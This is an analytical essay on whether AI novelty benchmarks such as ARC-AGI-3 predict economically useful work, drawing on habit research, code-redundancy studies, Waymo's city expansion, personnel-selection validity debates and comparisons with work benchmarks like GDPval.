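Few jobs require the kind of invention that ARC-AGI-4 targets. In their 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet at what point in the day a programmer at Google does something that a stored template couldn't cover. Chollet replied that everyone's day is full of things they have not prepared for. He gave the interview itself as an example, since Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. Patel kept asking for an example from the programmer's job. Chollet said that software development means dealing with novelty all the time. He thought a boss who had unknowingly hired a language model would probably notice on the first day.

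Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, not fewer. That forecast runs until June 2029, but even then the number of engineers will be poor evidence of how repetitive their work is, because cheaper software could lead companies to order much more of it and hire people to oversee it. His description of the models is less accurate now. He said that programmers used them to copy snippets for common actions, as they had used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. By 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve nearly all the problems that Sharma's team set in Brainfuck, a language with few snippets to copy, though it used Python to do so.

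Patel's questions point to an argument against giving novelty tests much weight. It has three steps:

1. Most of the work that people pay for consists of tasks close to ones that somebody has done before.
2. A system with broad enough training can do such tasks without acquiring new skills.
3. A system's failure on a novelty test is therefore weak evidence about how useful it is.

Chollet partly accepts this argument. He told Patel that memorization can automate almost anything "as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the mix of tasks doesn't change over time. When Patel asked whether most jobs were like that, Chollet conceded that there were potentially many things to automate, but insisted that automation isn't intelligence. The leading models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with suitable harnesses, so the argument matters mainly for cheaper models that still fail such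 tests, and for the next, harder test.

### How often people repeat themselves

Psychologists have measured repetition by interrupting people and asking what they are doing. In *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002), students wore a watch that chimed every hour and wrote down what they were doing, how often they had done it in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. An activity counted as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same location. Habits made up 35% of activities among 70 students who kept the diary for one day and named one activity at a time, and 43% among 209 students who kept it for up to two days and could name several. Ji and Wood (2007) put the figure at about 45% for diary studies that included people from the wider community.

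The habitual share varied widely by activity. Students washed and dressed by habit 88% of the time, but only 32% of their school work was habitual. The share for paid jobs was 55%. That figure is the most relevant here but also the least reliable, because jobs made up only about 1% of the larger diary, or roughly 60 entries.

These figures don't measure whether the content of an activity repeats. By this definition, a student who reads in the same library seat every evening has a habit, even though every page is new. Wood and colleagues were aware of this and classed studying and conversation as complex activities, in which people have to adjust to new information as it arrives. They classed driving, cooking and paying bills as less complex.

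Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, distinguished between starting an activity by habit and carrying it out by habit. A nurse may deliberately decide to take a blood sample and then take it by habit. The team asked 105 people in Britain and Australia about their current activity six times a day for a week. The participants had started 65% of their activities by habit and were carrying out 88% by habit. They rated how habitual their behaviour was, whereas the students in Wood's 2002 study reported how often and where they did things, so the higher figures don't show that life has become more repetitive since then.

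Labour economists usually call a task routine if a machine could do it by following rules that someone has written out in full. By this standard, driving through a city is non-routine, even for a commuter who takes the same streets every day, because nobody has written down all the rules. But companies now run driverless taxis, so trained systems can do some tasks that aren't routine in this sense.

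The argument holds only if tasks are close to a system's training data, and none of these studies measured that. They also measure time or activities rather than value. Airline pilots spend most flights on familiar procedures, but passengers also pay for the pilots' ability to handle a rare emergency.

### Familiar lines in unfamiliar programs

Researchers can measure repetition more directly in software, because they can compare a new program with a huge number of old ones. In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) asked how much of a new project a programmer with a broken keyboard could finish by only copying and pasting existing code.

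To find out, they collected 6,000 open-source projects with 420 million lines of code. They split each project into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and looked for runs of a given length that also occurred in other projects. A token counted as redundant if any matching run contained it. They ignored duplicate files and the standard lines that open most files, which would have inflated the result. The table gives the median redundancy for C projects. The last column ignores differences in the names programmers choose, such as those of variables.

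| Length of run | Approximate lines | Redundant, exact match | Redundant, ignoring names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 63.3% | 98.3% |
| 20 tokens | 3 | 7.8% | 59.5% |
| 35 tokens | 5 | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| 77 tokens | 12 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 120 tokens | 18 | 1.4% | 2.7% |

Almost every line of code in a typical project has a match elsewhere, but almost no 18-line passage does. Gabel and Su think the few long matches are mostly deliberate copies.

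The result also depends on how close a match has to be. If up to four of the 20 tokens may differ, the redundant share at that length rises from 59.5% to 98.5%. Comparing text also misses reworded equivalents, like the nested-list exercise in Olmo 3's training data. Modern training sets are also far larger than this collection. A current model's training data therefore probably contains more of a typical program than the table suggests, at every length.

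Whether programming is repetitive depends on the size of the pieces one compares. The first two steps of the argument must hold for pieces of the same size, but the first is easiest to defend for single lines and the second for whole programs. Nearly every line has been written before, but a system that only knows the lines still has to choose among them and put them in order, which is most of a programmer's job. If whole programs were repeats, a system could produce them by retrieval alone, but few are.

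The argument is sounder if the pieces are of moderate size and the system can reliably combine them, as current models generally can. In the Skill-Mix test, GPT-4 could already combine language skills in ways its training text almost certainly didn't contain. But this version of the argument gives novelty tests more weight, because combining familiar parts is a large part of what both Skill-Mix and ARC-AGI puzzles measure. A system that failed the puzzles because it lacked this ability might fail at work for the same reason, though it could also fail the puzzles for reasons that don't matter at work, such as trouble with grids.

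### Buying coverage with data

If a model can't handle tasks far from its training data, its developers can add data that covers more of those tasks. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made this case to Patel in a 2025 interview. Bricken said that even if AI progress stopped completely and developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", he would still expect white-collar work to be automated within five years. His reasons were that the work is worth so much and data about it is so easy to collect. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were good enough, given the right data.

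Patel asked what kind of data they had in mind. Douglas described a model that first trains on recordings of people's screens as they work and then practises on tasks whose outcomes are easy to judge, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. The recordings matter because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. A model that could not build a website at all would never earn a reward for building one.

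Douglas used the same reasoning to explain why robots lag behind coding models. The internet is full of code but has no comparable record of how people move in daily life. On this view, a task is easy for a machine if there is a lot of data about it, whether people find it habitual or demanding. That would help explain why language models learned to write essays before robots learned to cook, even though Wood's team classed essay writing, but not cooking, as complex.

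Automating a job is more profitable when many people do it. Patel pointed out that a company can spread the cost of training a skill over every copy of a model, while it has to train each human employee separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the data for one job costs $100 million. If 100,000 people do that job for $60,000 a year each, a model that replaced them all would save $6 billion a year and recover the cost of its data within a week, ignoring the cost of running it. If only 50 people do the job, recovering that cost would take 33 years. Most jobs also include odd tasks that come up once a year in one office, and nobody will pay to collect thousands of examples of those.

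Chollet and colleagues came close to the same view in January 2026. They wrote that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field, "with no new science needed", if the pre-training data covers the necessary knowledge and the task provides feedback that a machine can verify. They expected a search over the following one to two years for problems that are important and cheap enough to automate this way, and noted that many still cost too much. This is a large concession from the team behind the best-known novelty tests, because pre-training data covers the knowledge needed for a great deal of office work.

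The need for verifiable feedback excludes more kinds of work. Tests can show whether a program works, but a manager may not find out for years whether a hiring decision was good. Douglas thought longer tasks can be easier to judge, because an internet business either makes money or doesn't. That result is clear, but it is only one result for thousands of decisions, and it may take months to arrive. He accepted that waiting for feedback will make some fields slow, such as biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

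#### Unlimited skills and a changing world

Chollet objected to the idea of adding ever more skills because the number of possible skills is infinite. He told Patel that a system trained on millions of tasks has still seen "zero percent of the total space". This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, which concerns only the tasks that people pay for. If a thousand kinds of task made up 95% of paid work, a system that covered them could do that 95%, however many other tasks are possible.

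Chollet's point about change is stronger. He compares intelligence to finding a route across the map in a strategy game, where the player has never seen some areas and hasn't seen others for a while. A player with a complete and permanent map could memorize every route, but in real life the map keeps changing. Chollet adds that if the human environment had been stable enough, evolution would have given people fixed behaviours, like those of many insects, instead of the ability to learn. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary on the interview, treats the world's unpredictability as more fundamental to his position than any claim that language models can't generalize by definition, and suggests that he would trust larger models far more if he thought the world less complex.

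How much this matters depends on whether work changes faster than developers can retrain their models. A tax authority may announce new rules months in advance, which gives developers time to prepare examples. But when a colleague reorganizes the shared files overnight, anyone who needs a file the next day has to work out the new arrangement. No training set can include that change, though a model may still find the file by reading the folder names. This is a simple case of test-time adaptation, and the labels make it much easier than an ARC-AGI-3 game.

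### Learning on the job

Although Patel had argued against Chollet in 2024, Patel (2025) argued in a June essay that familiar jobs require learning too. He rejected the view that, even if progress stopped, the models of the time would transform the economy more than the internet had. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and concluded that it is hard to get humanlike work out of a language model. In his interview with Douglas and Bricken, he said that people get better at a job by doing it. A model can become quite good during a session as it learns what the user wants, but it loses all of that when the session ends.

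This objection applies to the second step of the argument. Editing a podcast is a familiar task, and the training data surely contains plenty of advice about it, but not what a particular host finds funny, which guests dislike being cut short, or what went wrong last month. A new human editor doesn't know these things at first but learns them.

Bricken replied that people often give models too little context and forget how much help humans need. Someone opening Photoshop for the first time, for example, would probably look for a video of another person using it. Douglas thought that models would start to learn on the job within a year or two, but he wasn't sure whether written notes would be enough or whether developers would have to keep updating a model's weights for each user. He also conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do. Zvi Mowshowitz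 answered Patel's essay in detail in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical on many points.

Results from 2026 support the case for written notes, at least over short periods. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC-AGI-3 games, with no change to its weights, once it could keep its earlier reasoning, and the coding agents in Sharma's experiments could reuse files from earlier problems. But each test covered only one game or one set of exercises, while an employee accumulates knowledge over months. Notes are also limited because a model can write down only what it notices, and some skills, such as a sense of how long a pause should last, are hard to put into words.

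By December 2025, AI companies were paying for simulated workplaces in which models could practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that training these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence isn't imminent if they won't.

Neither half of the dilemma seriously weakens the argument about repetitive work. Training in advance is useful even for a system that can learn on the job, because prior knowledge speeds up learning. A new employee who already knows Excel will understand the company's spreadsheets sooner. A system that never learns on the job could still be very useful in jobs that require little new learning, even if nobody would call it generally intelligent. But Patel's objection does limit which jobs would suit such a system.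 It would be better suited to processing standard insurance forms than to being someone's assistant for ten years.

### One new step in a hundred

Even a small amount of novelty can affect most jobs if each job has many steps. Suppose a job has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being familiar. If the steps are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are familiar is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

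Although 99% of the steps are familiar, 63% of the jobs contain at least one new step. A system that always fails on new steps and never on familiar ones would finish only 37% of the jobs, assuming that one failure ruins a job.

If the system succeeds on a share *q* of the new steps, its chance of finishing a job of *n* steps becomes (0.99 + 0.01*q*)^*n*.

| Share of new steps handled | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
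|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In a job of 100 steps, raising *q* from 0 to 0.9 increases the completion rate from 37% to 90%, although it changes the result on fewer than one step in a hundred. An ability that a system rarely needs can therefore account for much of its value. This weakens the argument's conclusion even if nearly all work is repetitive, provided that a novelty test measures something close to *q*.

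The calculation is also easy to misuse because its assumptions are pessimistic. New steps probably come in clusters. An accountant with a new client may have a strange week followed by months of ordinary ones. If the 1% of steps that are new all fell in one job out of ten, ten to a job, 90% of jobs would contain nothing new. A failed step also doesn't always ruin the job. For example, a coding agent that sees an error can try again.

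Handing new steps over to a person makes an even bigger difference. If one step in a hundred is new, a system that detects it and asks for help can do the other 99 alone, which makes it very useful even if it can't handle any novelty. If it doesn't detect new steps, someone has to check all 100, and much of the benefit disappears. The coding models that Karpathy tried had this problem, as they kept treating his unusual routine as a mistaken version of the standard one. ARC-AGI scores don't capture the difference, because a solver that reports that it is stuck gets the same zero as one that gives a wrong answer with confidence.

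### Self-driving cars in new cities

Driving is a good test of the argument, because most of it is habitual, a mistake can kill someone, and a car in fast traffic may have no time to hand control to a person. In 2024, Chollet said that a self-driving car from the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in New York, or in London, where people drive on the left, and that developers had to train it for each new city.

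Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since expanded quickly. It began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 2, 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed by September 15, the fourth new US city that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Waymo plans to start service in Munich in 2027 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*).

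In early July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo was still preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. The public could ride without supervisors eight to ten weeks later. This fits Chollet's claim that each city needs its own preparation, but it doesn't confirm it, because the cars may have been learning the city during the supervised period, or the company may have been checking that they could already drive there. Records of how often supervisors had to step in would help settle this. Interventions should start high in each new city and then fall if the cars had a lot to learn, but should be rare from the first day if they generalized well.

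Waymo's service has spread despite the need for preparation. The company can pay to add one city at a time, much as Douglas and Bricken proposed for office work. It opened in four cities in a month, which suggests that work done for one city helps with the next, although a larger budget could also explain the pace.

London would be a better test of Chollet's example, since a car that has learned to keep right would have to change much of how it drives at once. Waymo planned to start commercial service there in September 2026, but Popa reports that it still had no permit in the middle of that month. The lack of a permit doesn't show whether the cars can drive on the left.

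Rare cases are harder to cover than cities. Suppose a car meets a truly new situation once every 100,000 miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every ten years and could reasonably ignore the possibility on any given day, but a fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet ten in that week.

A fleet also has an advantage over human drivers, because once one car has met a situation, the company can train all its cars to handle it. In his interview with Douglas and Bricken, Patel raised the possibility that the same could happen in office work, with every copy of a model benefiting from what the others learned. Douglas thought the effect would be powerful even if models learned a thousand times less efficiently than people. By Chollet's measure, such a fleet would be a poor learner because it needs so much experience, but it would still drive skillfully.

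They would get one only for situations that some car had already met. The first car to meet a new situation has to rely on what it already knows, and its success depends on the ability that novelty tests try to measure. A first failure in a spreadsheet may waste an afternoon and give the developer a training example, but a first failure on a road may injure someone. The number of cities a company serves doesn't show how its cars handle new situations. Measuring that would require records of the first time any car met each kind of situation, before the company had trained on it.

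## Whether novelty tests predict useful work

Companies rarely publish records of how their systems handle new situations, so anyone choosing a system for a job has to rely on test scores. A score helps if it has predictive validity, meaning it predicts a later result that matters more than the test. A driving test has predictive validity if people who do well on it later have fewer accidents than people who barely pass.

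Researchers usually express how well a test predicts useful work as a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Psychologists have calculated such correlations for hundreds of thousands of workers, but there is much less evidence on AI systems.

### Ability tests and job performance

The closest human counterpart to a novelty test is a test of general cognitive ability, which contains verbal, numerical and spatial problems that the applicant has not seen before. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that scores on such tests correlate at 0.51 with job performance. Most of the field accepted this figure for two decades, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General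 Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22.

The last column of this table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher score would also be the better worker. Choosing between them by coin toss would give 50%. The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

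| Estimate | Correlation | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Studies since 2000 | 0.22 | 57% |

Much of the disagreement is about range restriction. An employer who hires only high scorers can't see how the rejected applicants would have performed. Because the employees' scores are similar, the correlation between test scores and job performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards.

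In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier researchers adjusted too much. Those researchers based the size of their adjustment on studies that tested applicants and followed the ones who were hired. But about 80% of studies tested people already in the job, and employers had rarely chosen those people by the test in question. Their scores should therefore vary almost as much as applicants' scores, and Sackett's team made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for one.

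Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the scores of existing employees are less varied too, because employers dismiss some people and promote others. They point to the US government's General Aptitude Test Battery, which supplied 88% of the studies behind the estimate of 0.31. Its manual reports how varied the scores were in each sample, and Hunter had calculated from these data that the typical spread was 0.67 of the spread in the whole working population. The simplest correction is

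corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among employees and *U* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. With *r* = 0.31 and *U* = 1/0.67, the result is 0.44. Ones and Viswesvaran accept that applicants for one job may be about 10% less varied than the working population, which lowers it to 0.40. They prefer a more elaborate correction that generally gives higher values.

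The figure of 0.31 is probably too low for those older studies, because a measured spread is better evidence than an assumption that the spread hardly changed. But the correction does not support 0.51 for recent studies, since even at full strength it would raise 0.22 only to about 0.32. The dispute is not over. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that recent journals have favoured studies with contrary findings, and both co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). On any of these figures, ability tests are useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but they predict poorly how any one of those people will perform.

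Personnel psychologists also distinguish signs from samples. A sign is a general trait that should matter for the job, while a sample is a piece of the job or something close to it. An ARC-AGI puzzle is a sign, and a test in which a model prepares a legal brief is a sample. In the 2022 estimates, structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40) did better than general ability. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, scored only 0.33, so the advantage of samples varies. Sackett and colleagues point out that samples are also of little use for hiring beginners who will learn on the job.

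### How practice changes the link

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman studied how well ability tests predict performance as people gain experience. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989) distinguishes consistent tasks, in which the same signal always calls for the same response, from inconsistent ones. On a consistent task, a beginner has to work out what to do, which takes attention and general ability. With practice the responses become automatic, and speed of perception and then speed of movement matter more.

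In one experiment, 100 students pressed keys on a number pad in response to two-letter codes. For example, "MM" meant middle row, middle column, so the correct key was 5. Over 810 trials, the average response time fell from 1,252 to 731 milliseconds, and the differences between students fell by half. General ability correlated moderately with performance at the start and less strongly by the end, while the correlation between performance and simple reaction speed rose.

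Inconsistent tasks don't allow this. If the right response keeps changing, people have to keep thinking, so those with higher general ability should keep their advantage however long they practise. Ackerman reports that performance did correlate more strongly with general ability on less consistent tasks.

These were motor skills practised for hours, and Ackerman excluded activities such as chess and solving physics problems. In real jobs, ability seems to predict performance for longer. Across 31 occupations in the US armed forces, with about 10,000 people, a test of verbal and mathematical ability predicted performance about as well for experienced personnel as for newer ones. This may be because people in most jobs keep meeting inconsistent tasks, even if the consistent ones take up more of the day.

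### Why the human results may not apply to machines

If Ackerman's finding applies to AI, it would support part of the argument about repetitive work. A novelty test would predict how well a system starts on a consistent job, but not how well it does after practice. The test would still predict performance on jobs that keep changing.

But Ackerman's students all began as novices and practised after the ability test, whereas a language model gets most of its practice before anyone tests it. It can be a novice at an ARC-AGI-3 game but already as practised at formatting a spreadsheet as it will ever be. Its novelty score may therefore be irrelevant to consistent work from the start. A model whose weights stay fixed also won't learn to do a job automatically by repeating it, though the notes it keeps may improve.

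A second difference is that a person who does well on a reasoning test has also learned to speak, run errands and deal with colleagues, so the score can indicate many abilities the test doesn't measure. A machine can do well on the test without having those abilities. No one would expect the program that won the last ARC-AGI-2 contest to answer an email, for example. A novelty score can indicate wider ability only in systems built for general use, and even then it is less informative if developers train for the test.

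The samples also differ. Studies of people cover thousands of workers from the same period. Studies of AI cover a few hundred models from a small number of companies, and many of those models are versions of one another. They were released over several years in which models improved at almost everything, so nearly any test will look predictive when a model from 2023 is compared with one from 2026. But a buyer chooses among current models, whose scores may be almost the same. This is range restriction again, so a correlation across several years of models can greatly overstate how much a test helps a buyer choose.

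### The claim that ARC-AGI signalled coding agents

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation claims that the "capstone achievement" of its first two benchmarks was to signal and measure the arrival of reasoning models, and of the coding agents built on them, from late 2024 to late 2025. It also claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading models began to reason about new problems.

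The dates fit the foundation's claim, but they leave little time for a forecast. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and o3 made its jump on ARC-AGI-1 that December. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex agent followed in the spring, so the jump on ARC-AGI-1 came a few months before these products at most. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, after Claude Code, and most of the progress on it came later that year, when many programmers were already using such agents. The foundation also made the claim in 2026, after the outcome was known.

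Scores on other benchmarks rose at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60, GPT-4o (May 2024) 1.77, the full version of o1 (December 2024) 2.28, and o3 2.51. OpenAI's models gained 0.17 in 14 months and then 0.51 in the next seven. Long reasoning does not explain all of the general rise, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 1.97 in October 2024 without it.

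The sizes of these steps are less certain than their order. *General capability*, an essay on capability scales, compares the scale Ho's team built to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily as large a gain as going from 85 to 100. Still, anyone following a broad set of benchmarks in late 2024 would have noticed a change.

ARC-AGI-1 did have one advantage over a general scale, which is that it could distinguish better reasoning from larger model size. Larger models alone had barely raised its scores, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. A general scale rises with both and can't separate them. On Ho's scale, GPT-4.5, a very large model that did not reason at length, stands 0.32 above GPT-4o, close to a small version of o1. The foundation therefore has a good case that ARC-AGI-1 identified the kind of change, but a weaker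 case that it predicted coding agents. Reasoning models probably improved at puzzles and at programming for the same reason, and one episode can't show that the next jump in a novelty score will also come with a useful product.

### A common factor across benchmarks

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single number that accounts for much of the difference between people. Language models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

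If a single number captures most of what benchmarks measure, a novelty test may be an expensive way to get the same information. The model that Ho's team used makes this assumption explicit. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. If the benchmark has a slope of 2, a model one unit above that difficulty is expected to score 88%.

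The team then tested how well *C* predicts a measure outside the scale, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. *C* accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length in models held back for checking. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, predicted task length worse than guessing the average, although many of the timed tasks also involved software. There were few models to compare, so that result may be a fluke, but it suggests that a benchmark can resemble a kind of work without predicting how well models do it.

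#### Tests of paid work on the same scale

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, asked whether tests of paid work measure anything beyond this general factor. Zhu used scores on 12 benchmarks from 96 configurations of leading models, each configuration being a model at one level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks represent paid work or multi-step use of tools, including GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The others cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

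The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, so the average loses only a little information. The gain disappeared with one family of statistical methods.

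Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Without any test scores, release date and model size accounted for 46% of the variation in the work benchmarks. Part of what looks like one ability is therefore the improvement of models over time, so Zhu recommends comparing models released in the same period.

Some evidence suggests that models' abilities have become less correlated. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports an analysis of 39 models in which one component explained as much as 92% of the variance until early 2024, but about 64% once specialized reasoning models appeared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component explained 90% in a core of five older benchmarks. In Zhu's data from July 2026, however, it still explained 79%. These shares depend on which models and benchmarks a researcher includes, so they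 don't establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second component, of borderline statistical significance, that is higher for models that are good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. If that component is real, an agent can be better at long practical tasks than its general score implies, which matters for automation.

None of these studies settles whether novelty tests add anything. Epoch AI's current capability index includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among its 59 benchmarks, so comparing those tests with the index partly compares them with themselves. A weak correlation with the general factor wouldn't show that a test adds anything, since random scores would also correlate weakly. The test must also improve a prediction. Zhu's method could check this by predicting GDPval scores from the general average, then adding ARC-AGI-3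 scores and seeing whether the error falls for models released at about the same time. Until the summer of 2026, nearly every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so there was almost no variation to correlate with other results.

### Novelty scores beside scores for real work

Three tests resemble paid work more closely than most benchmarks do. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. In the original version, experienced professionals compare a model's finished document, spreadsheet or design with one made by a person. Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard Zhu used, gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. These ratings show which models win more comparisons, but not what share of the work a model can do.

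The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animations and architectural plans. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at release succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That figure is more than a year old and doesn't show how well current models perform.

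FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, is the narrowest of the three. It grades a model's change to a software project on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Meeting this standard is harder than passing automated tests because maintainers also care about clarity and fit with the rest of the code. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 49.1%, the highest score in the company's comparison.

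Few models have published scores on both novelty tests and tests of useful work. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it announced GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did report a score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests using a computer to carry out tasks. The novelty scores below are for the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best official score | Practical test |
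|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — | OSWorld 2.0: 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | FrontierCode 2.0: 49.1% |

Between the two OpenAI models, the novelty score rose by 55 percentage points and the computer-use score by seven. Some of the novelty gain reflects how badly the standard harness suited GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference is too large for that to be the only reason. A company that judged the two models by their novelty scores would have expected a much bigger improvement in office work than it got. However, Astra finished each OSWorld task in about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for Sol. Understanding an unfamiliar program sooner may save a model time more often than it turns a failure into a success, but faster hardware or shorter answers could also explain the shorter times.

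The percentages in the last row depend partly on how hard the designers made each test, so they don't show that Fable 5.2 is twice as good at novelty as at programming. In Ho's formula, the same capability gives a high score on an easy benchmark and a low score on a hard one. The order of several models on both tests, or the change from one model to its successor, is more informative than the gap between two scores.

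#### Useful work ahead of the novelty score

The clearest case of models scoring low but proving useful comes from the foundation's own paper. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The same paper says that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had found a considerable market and that agents would transform software engineering. A forecaster who took the scores as a measure of usefulness would have concluded that these models could do almost nothing, while programmers were paying to use them. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol produced original mathematics when its score was also low.

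Scores near zero predict useful work especially poorly because a model that nearly works out a game can score the same as one that makes no progress. Two models that both score 0.3% could differ greatly at work. Scores near the maximum also fail to distinguish between models, and several models now score that high with the best settings.

#### The novelty score ahead of useful work

In December 2024, o3 scored more than 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Ten months later, newer agents failed at least 97% of the Remote Labor Index projects. An ARC puzzle fits on one screen and takes a person half a minute on average, while many of the projects took a freelancer days and required files in specialized formats. An agent could understand what the client wanted and still fail because it couldn't check how an animation looked. The tests differed in the length of the work, the tools it needed and its reliance on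 vision at least as much as in novelty.

### Choosing a test for the purpose

A sample of the job is the best starting point for forecasting which jobs machines will take over, as it often is in hiring. A publisher that wants to automate copy-editing should give several models last month's manuscripts and have its own editors mark the results. If it can't afford this, a general capability index is a reasonable substitute, because a simple average captures much of the variation in scores on work benchmarks. A novelty score alone is a poor choice, because in early 2026 it was too low to reflect how useful models already were, and a program that can only solve the novelty test can score very high.

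Work samples measure only what a candidate can do now, a weakness that human recruiters know well. Someone who writes a GDPval task has to decide in advance what the files contain and what a good answer looks like. The task doesn't include a client who changes the brief halfway through or a colleague whose instructions contradict it. An employer can expect a human recruit to learn to handle these situations, but a model that does well on a work sample may not.

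Novelty tests are more relevant to situations that nobody foresaw. They are the only tests discussed here in which a system has to find out what the task is, as a robot in a damaged building or an agent in an unfamiliar computer network would have to. But in such places the system's behaviour matters as well as its ability. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a wrong move loses the player a few points and the player can often undo it, so trying things to see what happens is a sensible strategy, but the same strategy could be disastrous in a hospital's records system. A safety assessment would need tests in which some moves can't be reversed and the system earns credit for stopping to ask for help.

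Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GDPval is relevant to OpenAI's definition and ARC-AGI-3 to the Foundation's, so a company can't use a score on one benchmark to support a claim under the other definition. Even a perfect GDPval score might not show that a system meets OpenAI's definition. Aguilera Briones treats claims under economic definitions as undecided until there is evidence that machines are replacing labour, which no benchmark provides.

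Under the foundation's definition, a low score is more informative than a high one. If a system needs many times more moves than people do to learn a simple game, and its harness isn't the cause, then it learns at least one skill less efficiently than humans can and doesn't meet the definition. A perfect score rules out only that failure, and every other skill would still need to be tested.
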